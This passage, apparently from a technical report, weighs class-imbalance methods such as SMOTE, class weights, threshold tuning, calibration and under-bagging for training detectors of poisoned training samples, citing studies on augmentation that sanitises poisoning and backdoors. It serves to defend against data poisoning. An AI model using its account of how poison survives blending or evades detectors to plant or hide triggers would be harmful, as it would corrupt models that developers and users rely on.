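Copying and weighting are no longer equivalent when training does more than minimise the sum. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each small random batch. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that the two methods give the same update on average, but that weighting makes the updates far more erratic. With weighting, nearly every batch contains only clean samples, and the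 occasional poisoned sample causes an enormous step. With resampling, half of each batch is poisoned and the steps are ordinary in size. By the paper's formula, the poisoned samples' term in the variance of the updates is 2,500 times larger with weighting than with resampling in the running example.

An and colleagues also analyze a one-parameter model that learns from one sample at a time. When two groups should count equally, training with resampling stays near the right solution for step sizes up to 2. With weights, the limit is 4 / (1 + ρ), or 0.0008 at the running example's ratio. Larger batches make the updates less erratic, but the example shows why training may fail if a developer adds a weight of 4,999 and keeps the old step size.

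Duplicating samples and weighting classes also have different effects in tree-based detectors, because some tree rules count rows. If each leaf (a final group in the tree) must contain at least 20 samples, 20 copies of one poisoned sample can form a leaf. A single copy with a class weight cannot, because it still counts as one row.

In large neural networks, class weights can also lose their effect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights shifted the networks' decisions early in training, but that networks with very different weights ended up with similar solutions. Removing samples did have a lasting effect. A network flexible enough to fit every training sample can bring the loss close to zero whatever the weights are. The effect of weights can fade slowly, though. With BERT, a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four passes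 through the data, the results for the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same early effect on CIFAR-10, and a clear influence when weights were combined with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not have this benefit. A developer who relies on class weights should therefore stop training early or penalise large parameters.

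Copying poisoned examples or increasing their weight gives the detector no new information about poison. If it trains on the same 200 texts thousands of times, it can memorise their topics and typing errors instead of learning what they have in common. Copying also repeats any wrong label. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) describes how, as copies are added, a decision tree forms smaller and more specific regions around the known rare samples, so that a new rare sample nearby falls outside them.

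Oversampling before setting test data aside can also inflate the detector's test score, because copies of the same poisoned sample end up in both the training and test data and the detector recognises them. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) estimate from a random sample of 300 applications that 37% of those using SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it.

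### SMOTE

Chawla and colleagues wanted the detector to learn broader regions, so they replaced copies with new points. Their method, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), picks a poisoned sample xᵢ and finds its five nearest neighbours among the other poisoned samples. It then chooses one of them, xⱼ, at random and places a new sample somewhere on the line between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

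Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two samples have features (6, 4) and (4, 3), then λ = 0.5 gives a new sample at (5, 3.5), which the detector treats as poisoned.

In mammogram data with 260 rare samples and 10,923 common ones, Chawla and colleagues found that heavy copying produced much larger decision trees than SMOTE did and recognised fewer of the rare samples. However, they made at most five synthetic samples per original and also undersampled the common class. The developer in the running example would need 4,998 per original to balance the classes with SMOTE alone. All 999,600 synthetic samples would lie on at most 1,000 line segments, because SMOTE places each one between one of the 200 originals and one of that original's five nearest neighbours. If the 40 poisoned samples from one account are variants of a single text, their nearest neighbours are probably variants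 too, and the synthetic samples will be little more than copies.

Intharah and colleagues cite work showing that when samples have many features, SMOTE preserves the rare class's average but reduces its spread. If xᵢ and xⱼ were unrelated draws from the poisoned class, the variance of a point between them would be two thirds of the class variance, which is the average of (1 − λ)² + λ². Nearest neighbours are more alike than unrelated draws, but with 200 samples and 768 features they may not be much more alike. The detector then learns that poisoned samples are more uniform than they are, and may give a low score to an unusual one. SMOTE also doesn't fix the shortage of evidence that Wang describes, because it computes every synthetic sample from the same 200.

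### Interpolating text and exact perturbations

The formula only works for features where a value halfway between two others makes sense, and there is no text halfway between two texts. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) notes that SMOTE was originally designed for continuous features only. For categorical features, Chawla and colleagues suggest giving each feature of the new sample the most common value among the original sample and its neighbours. Applied to text word by word, this rule would remove any trigger that sits at a different position in each poisoned sample.

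Later methods interpolate between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents texts. *SMOTExT* (2025) takes a point between the embeddings of two texts and has a language model turn it back into words. The result is often fluent, especially if the two originals are from the same domain, but it is of little use if the trigger is an odd string that the language model leaves out. EmbSMOTE instead uses the existing text nearest to the interpolated point. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) finds that retrieving texts this way can work better than generating them with a language model when there are several very uneven classes. With poisoned data, a search of the whole dataset will often return a clean text, which the detector then learns to flag, while a search of only the known poisoned texts just duplicates them.

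Images can be blended, but whether the poison survives depends on the attack. If two images carry the same patch in the same place, every blend of them carries it unchanged, because the patch's pixels are identical in both. If the patch is in a different place in each image, the blend has two faint patches. Xu and colleagues studied attacks that instead make tiny changes to each training image, and a blend of two such images contains both sets of changes in weakened form.

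There is some evidence that poisoned samples stop working when they are blended. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on images made by averaging pairs of training images (mixup) or pasting part of one into another (CutMix). Both methods greatly weakened poisoning attacks, and against backdoors CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images by 9%. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) hypothesises that mixing dilutes the altered samples until they no longer have an effect. A detector trained on SMOTE's blends might therefore learn to recognise samples that no attacker would submit. This evidence applies imperfectly to SMOTE, which mixes poisoned samples with each other, whereas Borgnia and colleagues' tests nearly always mixed a poisoned image with a clean one. A developer who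 knows the trigger could make better variants by adding it to clean samples, but could also simply search for the trigger.

### Borderline-SMOTE

Ordinary SMOTE spends as much effort on poisoned samples that are easy to recognise as on those that resemble clean ones. Han, Wang and Mao (2005), in *Borderline-SMOTE*, propose to build synthetic samples only from the second kind. For each poisoned sample, their method finds the m nearest neighbours in the whole dataset and counts how many are clean:

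- If all m are clean, the method treats the sample as noise and skips it.
- If at least half but not all are clean, the sample is "in danger", and the method uses it as a starting point for SMOTE.
- If fewer than half are clean, the sample is safe, and the method skips it too.

At a ratio of 4,999 to 1, the first rule may exclude nearly every poisoned sample. If m is 10 and the poisoned samples are spread among the clean ones, the chance that any of a poisoned sample's ten neighbours is also poisoned is about 0.2%, so the method would most likely skip all 200. To count as in danger, a sample needs between one and five poisoned neighbours out of ten, so poison must be 500 to 2,500 times as common around it as in the dataset as a whole. If the attacker instead submits near-identical texts, these may cluster so tightly that all of them count as safe. The method therefore suits only poison that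 is moderately clustered.

Han and colleagues tested the method on data with at least 6% of samples in the rare class, and chose m so that about half of the rare samples were classed as "in danger". A developer could likewise raise m, but at 10,000, most of the 200 poisoned samples would have at least one poisoned neighbour and none could have a poisoned majority. Nearly all would therefore be classed as in danger, and the method would become ordinary SMOTE.

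A second version also interpolates between each endangered sample and its nearest clean neighbour, with λ between 0 and 0.5 so that the new point stays closer to the poisoned sample. Han and colleagues found that this raised recall but made the two classes overlap, which lowered precision. If a poisoned text differs from a clean one only by its trigger, the new point would be labelled as poison but would be nearly the clean text with part of a trigger.

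### Moving the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold can have the same effect as rebalancing its training data. By the correction formula, a score of 50% after complete balancing corresponds to a probability of 0.02% before it. If both detectors estimate their probabilities correctly, the one trained on the original data flags exactly the same samples at a threshold of 0.02% as the balanced one does at 50%. The developer then doesn't have to retrain the detector, and its probabilities still match the actual rate of poisoning.

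A developer who can review 1,000 samples can set the threshold at the 1,000th highest score, which requires no known poisoned samples. Choosing a threshold to reach a certain recall is harder, because the developer needs enough known poisoned samples held out of training to estimate recall.

Lowering the threshold does not change how a detector ranks samples, so it cannot help a detector that has not learned a useful ranking, but rebalancing can. A neural network trained on the original data may learn little more than to give every sample the same low score, whereas balanced batches train it to distinguish the classes from the start. Rebalancing also matters when the detector is too simple to fit both classes. For example, a linear detector that cannot separate the classes will make some errors, and the class weight influences which ones, so changing the weight can change the ranking.

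Some detectors give too few distinct scores to adjust the threshold finely. A single decision tree gives all samples in a leaf the same score, so the developer has to flag all of them or none. Chawla and colleagues tried 17 thresholds on such a tree using speech-sound data, and SMOTE combined with undersampling did better throughout. However, Intharah and colleagues find that such gains shrink with stronger detectors.

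### Calibration after resampling

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, 10% of the samples it gives a 10% probability of being poisoned are poisoned. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured how rebalancing affects calibration on five public datasets of 768 to 8,000 rows, with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70. Liu trained two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

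The main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the test samples into ten bins by predicted probability and takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of rare samples. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of samples in each bin, so zero is best.

| Method | ECE, average of five datasets | ECE at ratio 70 | AUROC, average of five datasets |
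|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.395 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.846 |

SMOTE did little harm, but undersampling more than tripled the average expected calibration error (ECE). On the dataset with an imbalance ratio of 70, ECE rose almost fiftyfold. That dataset has only 34 rare samples, so undersampling left about 50 samples for training. As a control, Liu trained a random forest on a balanced random selection of the same size. Its ECE was 0.397, almost the same as the 0.395 after undersampling, and Liu concludes that the small training set was the main cause.

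The control does not establish this, because a balanced selection of 50 samples has the same artificial share of rare samples as the undersampled data. That distorted share could account for most of the error. When predictions are consistently too high, an ECE of 0.395 means they average about 41%, while the real share of rare samples is 1.4%. At β = 1/70, the correction formula turns a score of 0.41 into about 1%, which is close to the real share. Liu did not report testing the correction on the undersampled models.

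Liu also takes the good results with class weights as evidence that the harm comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing the loss. That may hold only for detectors like these random forests, whose trees grew until every leaf contained a single class. Such a leaf predicts 0 or 1 whatever the weights are. In logistic regression, a class weight of 4,999 would inflate the odds as much as 4,999 copies of each example in that class.

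The last two rows of the table show the effect of recalibration, in which the developer learns from held-out data how to turn scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Both brought the error of the SMOTE models below that of the models without resampling. Liu calls the loss in ranking negligible, because the AUROC after Platt scaling was only 0.002 lower than without resampling. But it was 0.019 lower than with SMOTE alone, which cancelled the improvement from SMOTE. The drop was partly because recalibration took 30% of the training data. Liu tested recalibration only after SMOTE, so the study doesn't show how well it would work after undersampling.

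The analytic correction needs no held-out data, but it failed for SMOTE. With gradient boosting, the correction raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.026. The correction is exact only if resampling changes only the share of the rare class, and Liu suggests that it failed because SMOTE also changes the distribution within that class. Another likely reason is that SMOTE had hardly raised the predictions, so a formula that assumes the full shift corrects too much.

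It is uncertain how well these results apply to poison detection, because the datasets are small tables, none of them about poisoning, and the highest imbalance ratio is about a seventieth of the running example's. ECE is also not very informative when poison is so rare. If 0.02% of samples are poison, a detector that gave every sample a 0.02% probability of being poison would have an ECE of zero without detecting anything, and even an ECE of 0.008 is forty times the share of poison.

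The analytic correction can be inaccurate when positives are very rare, even after plain undersampling. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) trained random forests to predict wildfires in part of Alberta. Each row covered a 10 by 10 kilometre square on one day, and 0.06% of the rows had a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the rows without fires, corrected the scores and added them up to predict the total number of fires. The total should not depend on the share of rows kept or on the forest's settings, but the highest prediction was more than 40% above the lowest. When they kept only 0.1% of the rows without fires, some forests predicted more than twice the actual number of fires.

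However, the correction magnifies small differences between high scores. In simulated data with β = 0.03, the highest scores from two forests were 0.984 and 0.952, and the correction turned them into 0.649 and 0.373. In the running example, β is 150 times smaller. A forest of 500 fully grown trees can give a score of 0.998 or 1 but nothing between them, and the correction turns these scores into 9% and 100%. Phelps and colleagues therefore advise against using the formula for tree-based models and recommend learning the correction from data. A companion paper, *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024), says that Platt scaling may be suitable after undersampling only if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

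Unlike using the analytic formula, learning the correction requires setting aside known poisoned samples, as measuring recall does. If the developer in the running example set aside 30% of the data, as Liu did, only 140 of the 200 poisoned samples would be left to train the detector.

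## Training several detectors on rebalanced subsets

Undersampling to complete balance trains the detector on 200 clean samples and ignores the other 999,600. To use more of them, a developer can train several detectors, each on all 200 known poisoned samples and its own random draw of 200 clean ones, and average their scores. A group of models whose outputs are combined is an *ensemble*, and building one this way is called *under-bagging*. Averaging tends to cancel errors that come from an unlucky draw of clean samples, but not errors that come from the poisoned samples, because every detector trains on the same ones.

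### How the methods choose their clean samples

Under-bagging draws clean samples independently for each detector. *A Review on Ensembles for the Class Imbalance Problem* (Galar, Fernández and colleagues, 2011) describes a variant called partitioning, in which the developer splits the clean samples into separate groups so that no two detectors share a clean sample.

A *balanced random forest* is under-bagging with decision trees and some extra randomness. For each tree, the developer draws 200 clean samples and makes 200 draws with replacement from the poisoned ones, so the tree trains on about 127 different poisoned samples, some more than once. At each split, the tree can choose only among a few randomly selected features. About 37% of the trees never trained on a given poisoned sample, so the developer can score it with those trees alone and estimate recall without holding any samples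 back, which is useful when poisoned samples are scarce. The estimate will be too high if those trees trained on near-copies of that sample from the same account.

The other common methods use *boosting*, which trains models one after another and gives more weight to the samples that earlier models got wrong. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, all samples start with equal weight. If the misclassified samples hold a share ε of the total weight after a round, the new model gets a vote of

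α = ½ ln[(1 − ε) / ε]

AdaBoost then multiplies each misclassified sample's weight by e^α and every other sample's weight by e^−α, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. When ε = 20%, the misclassified samples' weights double and the others halve before rescaling. Galar and colleagues point out that AdaBoost alone does not solve the imbalance problem, because it optimizes overall accuracy.

*EasyEnsemble* runs AdaBoost inside each balanced subset. It draws 200 clean samples, boosts for several rounds on those and the 200 poisoned ones, then repeats the process with a new draw. At the end, it adds up all the votes. Galar and colleagues used four draws with ten rounds each. In the running example, those 40 models would train on at most 800 clean samples in total, while under-bagging with 40 models would use up to 8,000.

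*RUSBoost* trains a single boosting sequence and draws new clean samples in every round. After each round it updates the weights of the whole dataset, including the samples it did not draw. A clean sample that earlier models got wrong therefore gains weight, but this affects training only if a later round draws that sample. Any one clean sample has about a 1% chance of being drawn over 50 rounds. Difficult clean samples of a common kind will appear in most draws, but those of a rare kind will not. The poisoned samples are in every round, so the boosting works mainly on them.

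*BalanceCascade* changes the pool from which it draws. After each round, it removes the clean samples that the current detector recognises with confidence. Nanni, Fantozzi and Lazzarini, in *Coupling different methods for overcoming the class imbalance problem*, explain the reasoning: if one model already classifies a sample correctly, the sample is probably redundant for the next. To shrink the pool from 999,800 to 200 over nine removals, each removal has to keep a fraction

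f = (200 / 999,800)^(1/9) ≈ 0.39

The pool of clean samples falls to about 388,000 after one removal, 22,700 after four and 200 after nine, so only the most difficult ones remain for training the last detectors.

| Method | Clean samples for each new model | Focus on hard clean samples | Training in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-bagging | New random draw | None | Yes |
| Balanced random forest | New random draw | None | Yes |
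| EasyEnsemble | New draw for each subset, kept for all its boosting rounds | Only within the subset | Yes, by subset |
| RUSBoost | New random draw, weighted by earlier errors | Only if the draw includes them | No |
| BalanceCascade | Random draw from those not yet clearly recognised | Strong, and growing each round | No |

### The variance of an average

Suppose a developer could repeat the whole procedure with new data. The score that one detector gives to a certain sample would vary between repetitions, with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two detectors in the same ensemble. The average of T scores has a variance made up of T variances and T(T − 1) covariances, divided by T²:

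variance of the average = [Tσ² + T(T − 1)ρσ²] / T² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/T

Adding detectors shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/T, which in under-bagging comes from the random draws of clean samples and from any randomness in training. It does not change ρσ², because that part comes from the 200 poisoned samples that all the detectors share.

In the earlier example of estimating the difference between the average poisoned and the average clean sample, the variance for one balanced detector is proportional to 1/200 + 1/200. All the detectors share the same 200 poisoned samples, so the correlation ρ between their estimates is ½, and averaging T detectors reduces the variance to a value proportional to 1/200 + 1/(200T). The typical error of one balanced detector is 41% higher than that of a detector trained on all the clean samples. Averaging ten detectors reduces this excess to 5%, and averaging fifty reduces it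 to 1%. A single detector trained on the same poisoned samples and 10,000 clean ones does as well as the fifty in this example, because its variance is proportional to 1/200 + 1/10,000.

Averaging reduces variance even less if each account's poisoned samples are variants of one text. If the 200 samples are equivalent to only five independent ones, the shared part is 1/5 instead of 1/200, ρ is about 98%, and averaging can remove at most about 2% of the variance, however many detectors are used.

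The developer can lower ρ by giving each detector a different selection of poisoned samples, as a balanced random forest does, but this doesn't necessarily lower ρσ². In the same example, drawing the poisoned samples with replacement lowers ρ from ½ to ⅓ but makes each detector noisier, raising σ² by half, so ρσ² doesn't change. Decision trees can still benefit, because a small change in the data can completely alter a tree's splits, and averaging the trees smooths out those jumps.

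Flagging only the samples that two detectors both flag improves precision much less when the detectors share false alarms. Suppose each detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors were independent, requiring both to flag a sample would lower recall to 81%, but it would also lower the false-positive rate to 0.01% and raise precision from 1.8% to 62%. If the detectors shared half of their false alarms, the combined false-positive rate would be 0.5% and precision would stay below 4%.

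### Under-bagging and class weights

A class weight also lets a detector use all the clean samples, and it needs only one model. Wallace, Small and colleagues argue in *Class Imbalance, Redux* (2011) that an ensemble trained on balanced subsets will often succeed where other strategies fail. *Reading Notes*, a blog summary of the paper, quotes their objection to weights. When a detector can separate the data perfectly, weights lose their effect, as they can in large neural networks, but removing clean samples still moves the boundary between the classes. Wallace and colleagues expect weights to fail more often as the rare class gets rarer, and to work better as the training set grows. In their experiments, weights and SMOTE competed well with under-bagging when there were few features, but did no better than leaving the imbalance alone when there were many.

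Takahashi (2024), in *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, works out the comparison for a linear detector and two clouds of points, in the limit where the numbers of features and samples grow together. The derivation uses the replica method, a heuristic technique from statistical physics, and simulations agreed closely with it. If K detectors each train on a balanced subset, their average score for a new poisoned sample behaves like

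B + m + √q · ξ + √(v/K) · η

where ξ and η are independent normal noise. B shifts all scores equally, and m measures how well the detectors line up with the true difference between the classes. For a clean sample, m has a minus sign. Averaging shrinks only the last term, so this has the same form as the general formula, with q in place of ρσ² and v in place of (1 − ρ)σ².

Suppose B = 0, m = 2 and q = v = 1, with noise of variance 1. One detector with its threshold at zero then has a false-positive rate of 7.9% and a recall of 92%. Using fifty detectors lowers the false-positive rate to 2.4% and raises recall to nearly 98%. Infinitely many detectors would lower the false-positive rate only slightly further, to 2.3%, and in the running example their precision at that threshold would still be only 0.9%.

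Takahashi finds that under-bagging keeps improving as clean samples are added to a fixed number of rare ones, while a single undersampled detector hardly changes in performance. The gain is largest when rare samples are few, clean ones are plentiful and the two classes do not overlap much. With 200 poisoned samples and 768 features, each balanced subset has fewer samples than features, so a linear detector can fit it perfectly. The running example could therefore be a case where averaging helps most.

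However, a single detector with well-chosen class weights and a penalty on large parameters came within about 1% of under-bagging. This qualifies the objection by Wallace and colleagues, because the weights still matter on separable data when there is a penalty. The usual default, which makes the two classes count equally, did far worse when the rare class was small and the imbalance large. Takahashi saw the same pattern with real images, 50 of T-shirts and up to 3,000 of shirts. The best weight on the common class was several orders of magnitude below the default, and finding it took 400 further labelled images. A developer with 200 poisoned samples in total would have to take the tuning samples out of the training data. The best argument for under-bagging in this setting is that it needs no such tuning.

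Broader experiments also favour simple ensembles. Galar and colleagues compared methods on 44 datasets, using decision trees as the base model, and found that random undersampling combined with bagging or boosting did well against more elaborate designs. Ensembles also beat single trees trained after resampling, and most bagging methods were significantly better with 40 models than with 10. But the score they call AUC is the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate at a single threshold. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would score 0.945, although 98% of its alarms would be false in the running example. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the methods order the top of the list. Shanmugam, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2024), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Intrusion Detection*, test EasyEnsemble and RUSBoost at higher ratios, up to 1,000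 to 1, but the rare class in their data is the harmless traffic, so they don't fill this gap.

### Hard clean samples and wrong labels

The variance formula leaves out errors that nearly every small detector makes. Suppose again that 1,000 of the clean samples are in a language that few contributors use. Of fifty detectors with 200 clean samples each, only about nine will have trained on any text in that language. If the other 41 give texts in that language high poison scores, the average score will also be high, and adding more detectors of the same kind won't lower it.

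Larger draws of clean samples would help. Complete balance is conventional but not required, so the developer could instead divide all the clean samples into fifty groups of 19,996, which would give each detector about 20 texts in the rare language. Each detector would still have about 100 clean samples for every poisoned one, but a moderate class weight or a lower threshold can handle that imbalance.

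BalanceCascade addresses the same problem by removing clean samples that earlier detectors classify correctly and keeping those they misclassify. If the early detectors wrongly flag the 1,000 texts, these stay in the pool and would make up about 4% of it after four removals. A draw of 200 would then include about nine of them, and the next detector could learn that the language is harmless.

However, BalanceCascade discards clean samples permanently and on little evidence. In the schedule above, the first removal discards about 612,000 clean samples based on the scores of a detector trained on 400. Some of the discarded samples may lie close to the decision boundary and would have been informative later. The later detectors also train only on unusual clean samples, so their training does not keep their scores low on ordinary ones. If those scores are high enough, they can outweigh the early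 detectors' correct low scores in the final sum.

Focusing on hard samples is riskier when some labels are wrong. Suppose the attacker submitted another 50 poisoned samples that the developer missed and labelled clean. A random draw of 200 clean samples has only about a 1% chance of including any of them, so they barely affect under-bagging. In BalanceCascade, they resemble the known poison, so they stay in the pool each time a detector correctly flags them. If all 50 remain at the end, they make up a quarter of the last 200 "clean" samples, and the final detector learns to pass samples it should flag. The developer could reduce this risk by reading the last few hundred remaining samples before training on them, which might also uncover the hidden poison.

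Boosting can also give a mislabelled sample too much weight within a single subset. Each of the 400 samples starts with 0.25% of the total weight. If AdaBoost gets one of them wrong five rounds in a row, with ε at 20% each time, that sample's weight rises to 24%. If its label is wrong, the next model's training will strongly favour fitting that error. A clean sample wrongly labelled as poisoned harms all five methods, even without boosting, because most or all of the detectors train on it.

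### Combining the scores

Each detector trains on balanced data, so its scores need the correction for undersampling before anyone reads them as probabilities. The order of correcting and averaging matters more than one might expect. Suppose two detectors give a sample scores of 0.5 and 0.9998:

- Averaging the scores gives 0.75, which the correction turns into a 0.06% probability of poison.
- Correcting each score first gives 0.02% and 50%, which average to 25%.
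- Averaging the log odds and then correcting gives 1.4%.

The choice of rule also changes the ranking. A sample that scores 0.8 with both detectors ranks above this one if the developer averages the raw scores, and below it under the other two rules. Correcting first gives a single confident detector a lot of influence, which is useful if its confidence is justified but harmful if it has memorised something irrelevant. Averaging log odds is a compromise, but it fails when a tree returns a score of exactly 0 or 1, because the log odds are then infinite.

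Counting votes is simpler but loses more information, because fifty detectors can produce only 51 different totals. If 10,000 samples get all fifty votes, a developer who can inspect only 1,000 cannot use the totals to choose among them.

The correction formula does not apply to the later rounds of BalanceCascade, because BalanceCascade discards the clean samples that look cleanest instead of a random selection. Boosting also changes the weights within each class, so a developer who wants probabilities from EasyEnsemble or RUSBoost needs to recalibrate the scores on held-out data.

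### Training and scoring costs

Fifty detectors with 200 clean samples each can use at most 10,000 different clean samples, or 1% of the total. If the developer partitions the clean samples, it takes 4,999 detectors to use each one once. If the developer instead draws each detector's samples independently, 4,999 detectors would still miss about 37% of the clean samples, and covering 99% would take about 23,000 detectors. Complete coverage is rarely a sensible goal, though, because by the variance calculation fifty detectors already remove nearly all the noise that averaging can remove.

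Training the fifty detectors takes little compute, because one pass reads 50 × 400 = 20,000 samples, compared with a million for a detector trained on the full dataset. But the developer must then score the whole dataset with every detector, which takes 50 million evaluations instead of one million. RUSBoost needs about 50 million evaluations during training alone, because it updates every sample's weight after each round.

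The extra running time hardly matters for small models on tabular data. A model that scores a million samples a second would need 50 seconds for all fifty passes. *CLIMB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for imbalanced tables, lists a runtime of about 4 milliseconds for a single undersampled model on one dataset. Ensembles built by undersampling took from 183 milliseconds, for the balanced random forest, to 392 milliseconds. That is a large proportional increase, but still under half a second. Such short runtimes made it practical for *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (2026) to try between 20 and 200 models when tuning these ensembles.

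Scoring takes much longer with large neural detectors. One that scores 50 texts a second takes about five and a half hours to go through a million, and fifty of them take more than eleven days on the same hardware. Training each detector on a small subset saves compute, but not enough to make up for this. If training on a sample takes three times as much compute as scoring it, and training takes three passes, then a single detector trained on everything uses the equivalent of 10 million evaluations in total, while the ensemble uses about 50 million. A single detector trained on 20,000 clean samples uses only 1.2 million, and in the example of the two averages its typical error is 0.5% above the minimum. Takahashi likewise calls the amount of computation under-bagging requires a serious problem for deep networks.

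A developer can get most of the benefit with less compute by having the fifty detectors share one large encoder, with a small classifier for each detector on top. The encoder, which uses most of the compute, then runs only once per text. If the small classifiers are linear and the developer averages their log odds, the ensemble reduces to one linear classifier whose weights are the averages of the fifty classifiers' weights, and scoring takes no more compute than with a single detector.

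The developer can also score everything with one detector and use the full ensemble only on the 20,000 most suspicious samples. This takes about 2 million evaluations instead of 50 million. It misses any poisoned sample that the first detector ranks below the cutoff, so the developer should set the cutoff to include many more samples than people can review.

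## When rebalancing improves detection

Resampling costs a developer clean samples, accurate probabilities or computing time. The argument that it is worth the cost has four premises:

1. The imbalance between poisoned and clean samples causes the detector to fail.
2. Rebalancing removes that cause.
3. The improvement is larger than a tuned threshold or class weights would give.
4. The improvement persists at the real share of poison.

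The third premise is about resampling specifically, because class weights are also a form of rebalancing. Experiments support the first two premises for some kinds of detector and mostly contradict the third. Few have tested the fourth properly. The experiments come from fraud detection, network security, medicine and collections of standard datasets. None of those described here trained a detector on poisoned samples, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to detecting poisoning.

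### Imbalance as the cause of failure

In theory, class imbalance alone doesn't cause training to favor a worse detector. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) shows that if the samples are independent draws from one distribution, a detector that predicts the true probabilities has the highest possible expected AUROC. The true probabilities also minimize expected cross-entropy at any imbalance ratio. A detector that fails must therefore have another problem, such as too few rare samples or a model that cannot fit them.

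Their experiments support this. They trained seven kinds of model on 73 public datasets, leaving out those on which CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, had an AUROC above 0.99. On the remaining datasets, CatBoost had the best average AUROC of all the models without any balancing, and also the lowest ordinary loss.

Some of the difficulty attributed to imbalance comes from overlap between the classes. Intharah and colleagues measured overlap in 238 two-class tasks by looking at the five nearest neighbours of each rare sample. The share of rare samples near or surrounded by the other class correlated at only 0.25 with the imbalance ratio. Two thirds of the tasks also had fewer than ten rare samples per feature. The running example has 200 poisoned samples and 768 features, or about a quarter of a poisoned sample per feature.

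According to Intharah and colleagues, *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* compared ten strategies on 13 datasets and found that leaving the data alone was competitive on most of them. One of the researchers' modified versions of SMOTE looked promising, but only when they made the imbalance more extreme. Researchers usually raise the imbalance ratio by removing rare samples, which also leaves the model with fewer examples, so such a test cannot separate the effect of the rare class's small share from the effect of its small count.

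### The effect on training

Rebalancing changes which errors a detector makes. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor balanced the data with SMOTE, a decision tree's average loss fell by 23% on the rare class and rose by 74% on the common class. The tree also ranked samples better, with its AUROC rising from 0.790 to 0.808. CatBoost's average loss fell by 19% on the rare class and rose by 44% on the common class, but its AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.887.

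Elor and Averbuch-Elor do not explain this difference between weak and strong models. For the decision tree, one likely reason is the minimum leaf size, which they set between 0.5% and 4% of the training samples. If the rare class is smaller than that, its samples cannot fill a leaf on their own until oversampling adds more. In the running example, a minimum of 0.5% would be 5,000 samples, 25 times the number of poisoned ones. A developer could get a similar benefit by allowing smaller leaves.

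Balancing also helped weaker models in a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues describe. The benchmark covered 85 oversampling methods and 104 datasets. SMOTE raised the average AUROC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881, and that of support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin, from 0.857 to 0.900. The benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds.

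Large neural networks may need balanced data only for training their final classifier. Kang and colleagues (2020), cited by Intharah and colleagues, studied image datasets in which most classes have few examples. The networks did better when they learned their features from the original data and only the final classifier was retrained on balanced samples. A developer whose detector puts a small classifier on top of a large encoder could likewise balance only the classifier's training data.

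### Comparison with a tuned threshold

Many experiments compare a balanced detector with an unbalanced one at a threshold of 50%. This favours balancing, because an unbalanced detector seldom gives a rare sample a probability that high. Elor and Averbuch-Elor added the missing comparison by choosing a threshold on separate validation data. They measured the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall both are:

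F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores for six of the seven models. The last column shows the best of five oversampling methods, including simple copying and SMOTE. XGBoost and LightGBM are gradient-boosting programs like CatBoost.

| Model | No balancing, 50% threshold | No balancing, tuned threshold | Best oversampling, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
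| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.411 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.477 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.504 | 0.514 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.529 |

Oversampling improved every model at the 50% threshold. For the three gradient-boosting programs, tuning the threshold instead gave nearly as much gain or slightly more, and it takes less computation because it needs no retraining. For the neural network, tuning the threshold gave only about half of the gain from oversampling.

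*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* criticises this comparison for tuning the threshold only for the unbalanced models, since balancing combined with a tuned threshold might have done better still. It also criticises the comparison for leaving out undersampling and for coding categories as whole numbers, which makes SMOTE's interpolated values implausible. In a separate test, Elor and Averbuch-Elor did tune the threshold for both balanced and unbalanced models, and concluded that balancing then helped only the neural network and the support vector machine. The critics read the same results as showing gains for LightGBM and XGBoost too.

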